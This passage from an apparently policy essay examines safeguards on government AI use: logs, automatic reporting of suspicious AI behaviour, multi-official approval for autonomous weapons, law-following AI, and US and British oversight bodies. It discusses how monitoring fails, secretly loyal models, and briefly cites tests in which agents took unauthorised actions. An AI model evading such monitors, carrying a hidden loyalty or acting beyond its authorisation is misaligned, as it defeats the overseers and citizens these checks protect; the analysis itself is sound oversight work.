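
This gives some support to the 2026 cyber programmes, which gave defenders a head start. It counts against the original idea of giving heads of government the best advisers first, because strategic advice is the capability that Davidson and colleagues most want to spread. A president could still use such an adviser before the public did, but Davidson and colleagues would want opposition parties, auditors and foreign governments to have it too. That could be difficult, because an opposition party may have the right to use a model but be unable to afford as much computing power as the president.

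### Records and automatic reports

Forethought proposes that agencies comprehensively log how they use AI and that the law treat these logs as federal records. Investigators from a body such as GAO, Congress's auditor, could examine them later. Logs are most useful for revealing patterns. One request to find a weakness in a computer network may be legitimate, but a log might show that an official found 40 weaknesses and reported only 35 for repair.

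The agency could defeat the system by classifying the logs, deleting them or using a tool that keeps none. There may also be far too many logs for people to read, as Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents suggests. Reviewing logs also comes too late to prevent some harms. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single bad response from a military system could be catastrophic.

Logging can become a tool of control if it covers citizens as well as officials. The critic of Plan A objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. By the critic's account, the plan guarantees full privacy for computing power equal to at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while up to a million times as much, or 100 billion chips' worth, would have none. The plan's side replies that it would still work with a much larger private share and that the alternatives would probably bring worse surveillance.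 The distinction between officials and citizens is easier to draw for a ministry, because the law can require logs of what officials do with the state's systems without requiring logs of what everyone else does.

A log helps only if someone looks at it, so Forethought also suggests software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that secretly approves intelligence surveillance. The agency or an outside contractor would run the software. It could catch an unlawful search even if everyone involved wanted to hide it.

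False alarms are a serious problem because unlawful requests are rare. Suppose an agency's AI handles a million tasks a month, ten of which are unlawful, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the lawful tasks. The committee would receive nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. Its staff could investigate a sample or focus on the worst allegations, but either way they would miss some abuses. The agency might also control the settings that determine what gets flagged, and a committee led by the president's allies might ignore the reports.

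*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities in a government-run project, similar to an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the American system cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff on the AI project would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Reports would go to a board, auditors, a risk team and officials in the executive branch.

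She would also let staff dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. This could reveal problems that nobody programmed the software to look for, but it works only while the project still has human staff.

### Approval by several officials

A military could require several officials to approve an order before a large group of autonomous weapons carries it out. It could instead keep the ordinary chain of command and give each junior officer control of only a few weapons, so that a general who wanted to surround parliament would still have to persuade many people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that larger changes in objectives could require more approvals, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

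Suppose an unlawful order needs approval from three officials, each with a 50% chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if a president can choose the three from 30 candidates, half of whom would approve, the president can pick three who will. Who appoints the officials therefore matters more than how many there are. At least one official should answer to someone other than the president, such as a court or the legislature.

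Approvals also take time, and the ship with 50 seconds to stop four missiles cannot wait for three signatures. The rule would therefore need an exception for defensive fire, which a determined leader could exploit. Davidson and colleagues also propose an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. This has the same problem, because whoever holds the switch can disable an army.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

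*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building refusal into the systems themselves. In high-stakes settings such as government, an AI agent would be loyal to the people it works for but would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law for them. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Developers would train agents to refuse, and legislatures would require them to do so.

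Earlier proposals usually involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability. They also think the threat of lawsuits is too weak a deterrent in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

The proposal would give AI systems the same duty to obey the law that human staff already have. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law on principals and agents assumes an agent has this duty independently of the principal. For example, an employee who commits fraud for an employer is still guilty of fraud. If an AI without this duty replaces the employee, the employer no longer has a subordinate with a personal reason to refuse illegal orders.

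A law-following system would be most useful against plainly illegal orders. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in some emergencies, but the National Assembly can end it. An AI commander might therefore have accepted the declaration but refused to stop legislators from voting. Cases would be harder when two authorities disagree about what the law requires, or when an official gives the system false information about events. A president could also obtain a favorable legal opinion, or have the system retrained until it obeys.

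Some harmful acts may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI does it at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, and nobody is sure how to apply this to a machine. The field has not settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they agreed.

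In principle, a law-following model is compatible with the Pentagon's demand that suppliers permit "any lawful use", since it would refuse only unlawful uses. The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful, and how quickly, when the model refuses an order that a commander considers lawful. If the model wrongly refused an order during an attack, people could die. It might be safer to let the model refuse orders to act against the country's own legislature or citizens, but have it only record and report possible legal problems with most other orders.

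### Equal tools and rules for legitimate use

Legislatures can make little use of records they cannot understand. Forethought wants lawmakers and judges to have their own training, technical experts and AI tools, and it proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress. Staff who answer to Congress or the courts would run the AI tools, and could use them to check an agency's claim that a system is accurate or to find contradictions in thousands of pages of evidence.

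However good the tools were, they could not find evidence the agency had withheld. They could also share a hidden fault with the agency's system if both used the same model. Agencies' early access to models under the June executive order could leave legislators further behind unless legislative staff receive the same models.

Davidson and colleagues' candidate rules for legitimate use combine several of these safeguards. Besides following the law and distributing control of military AI, they propose that:

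- AI should refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty
- military AI should come from several independent developers
- strong cyber capabilities should first protect AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure
- AI-assisted weapons research should have significant government oversight
- government AI should not serve a party's or a leader's private interests

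Developers could put such rules in the documents that describe how their models should behave, and governments could write them into contracts. The rule about several developers would limit the damage from one secretly loyal model, but only if the suppliers did not all build on the same company's AI. The rule about private interests would clearly forbid planning a president's campaign, but it would be much harder to apply to a speech defending the government's budget, because such a speech serves both the public and the party.

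A government cannot change contract terms alone, so Davidson and colleagues expected those terms to last. But a government can drop the supplier instead, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. Rules in a statute would be harder to escape than contract terms, but getting them passed would also be harder than agreeing a contract.

### Arrangements in the United States and Britain

The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside audits of AI companies. Good auditors might discover a secret loyalty if they could examine the training data, but an audit of a company does not show whether a president is misusing its product. The administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the voluntary accord, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and companies can stop using outside evaluators or limit their access.

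A government testing centre could provide a more independent check, but the Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly placed to do so. Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

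Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could be true. More influence might improve the testing of companies' models, but a body that answers to the president cannot be the main check on the president's own use of AI.

Other problems at the centre do not depend on anonymous sources. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, Congress has less evidence to judge the models or the centre.

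AISI, the centre's much better-funded British counterpart, is not independent of ministers either, because it is part of a government department. It does publish results that embarrass developers, including those from the tests in which agents took unauthorised actions, and legislators and journalists can use these results. But it tests models and does not supervise how ministers use them.

Britain has a stronger form of shared approval for some secret powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's communications generally needs a warrant from a minister and then approval from a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. The chief commissioner reports on the system every year, and Parliament receives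 the report without its most sensitive parts.

This arrangement has a second approver outside the minister's chain of command, a procedure for emergencies and a public account of secret work. A similar rule could require a judge's approval before an agency used AI to search for patterns across the whole population's records. The current law regulates surveillance powers, so it does not require a judge to approve a minister's use of an AI adviser or a commander's use of a targeting system.
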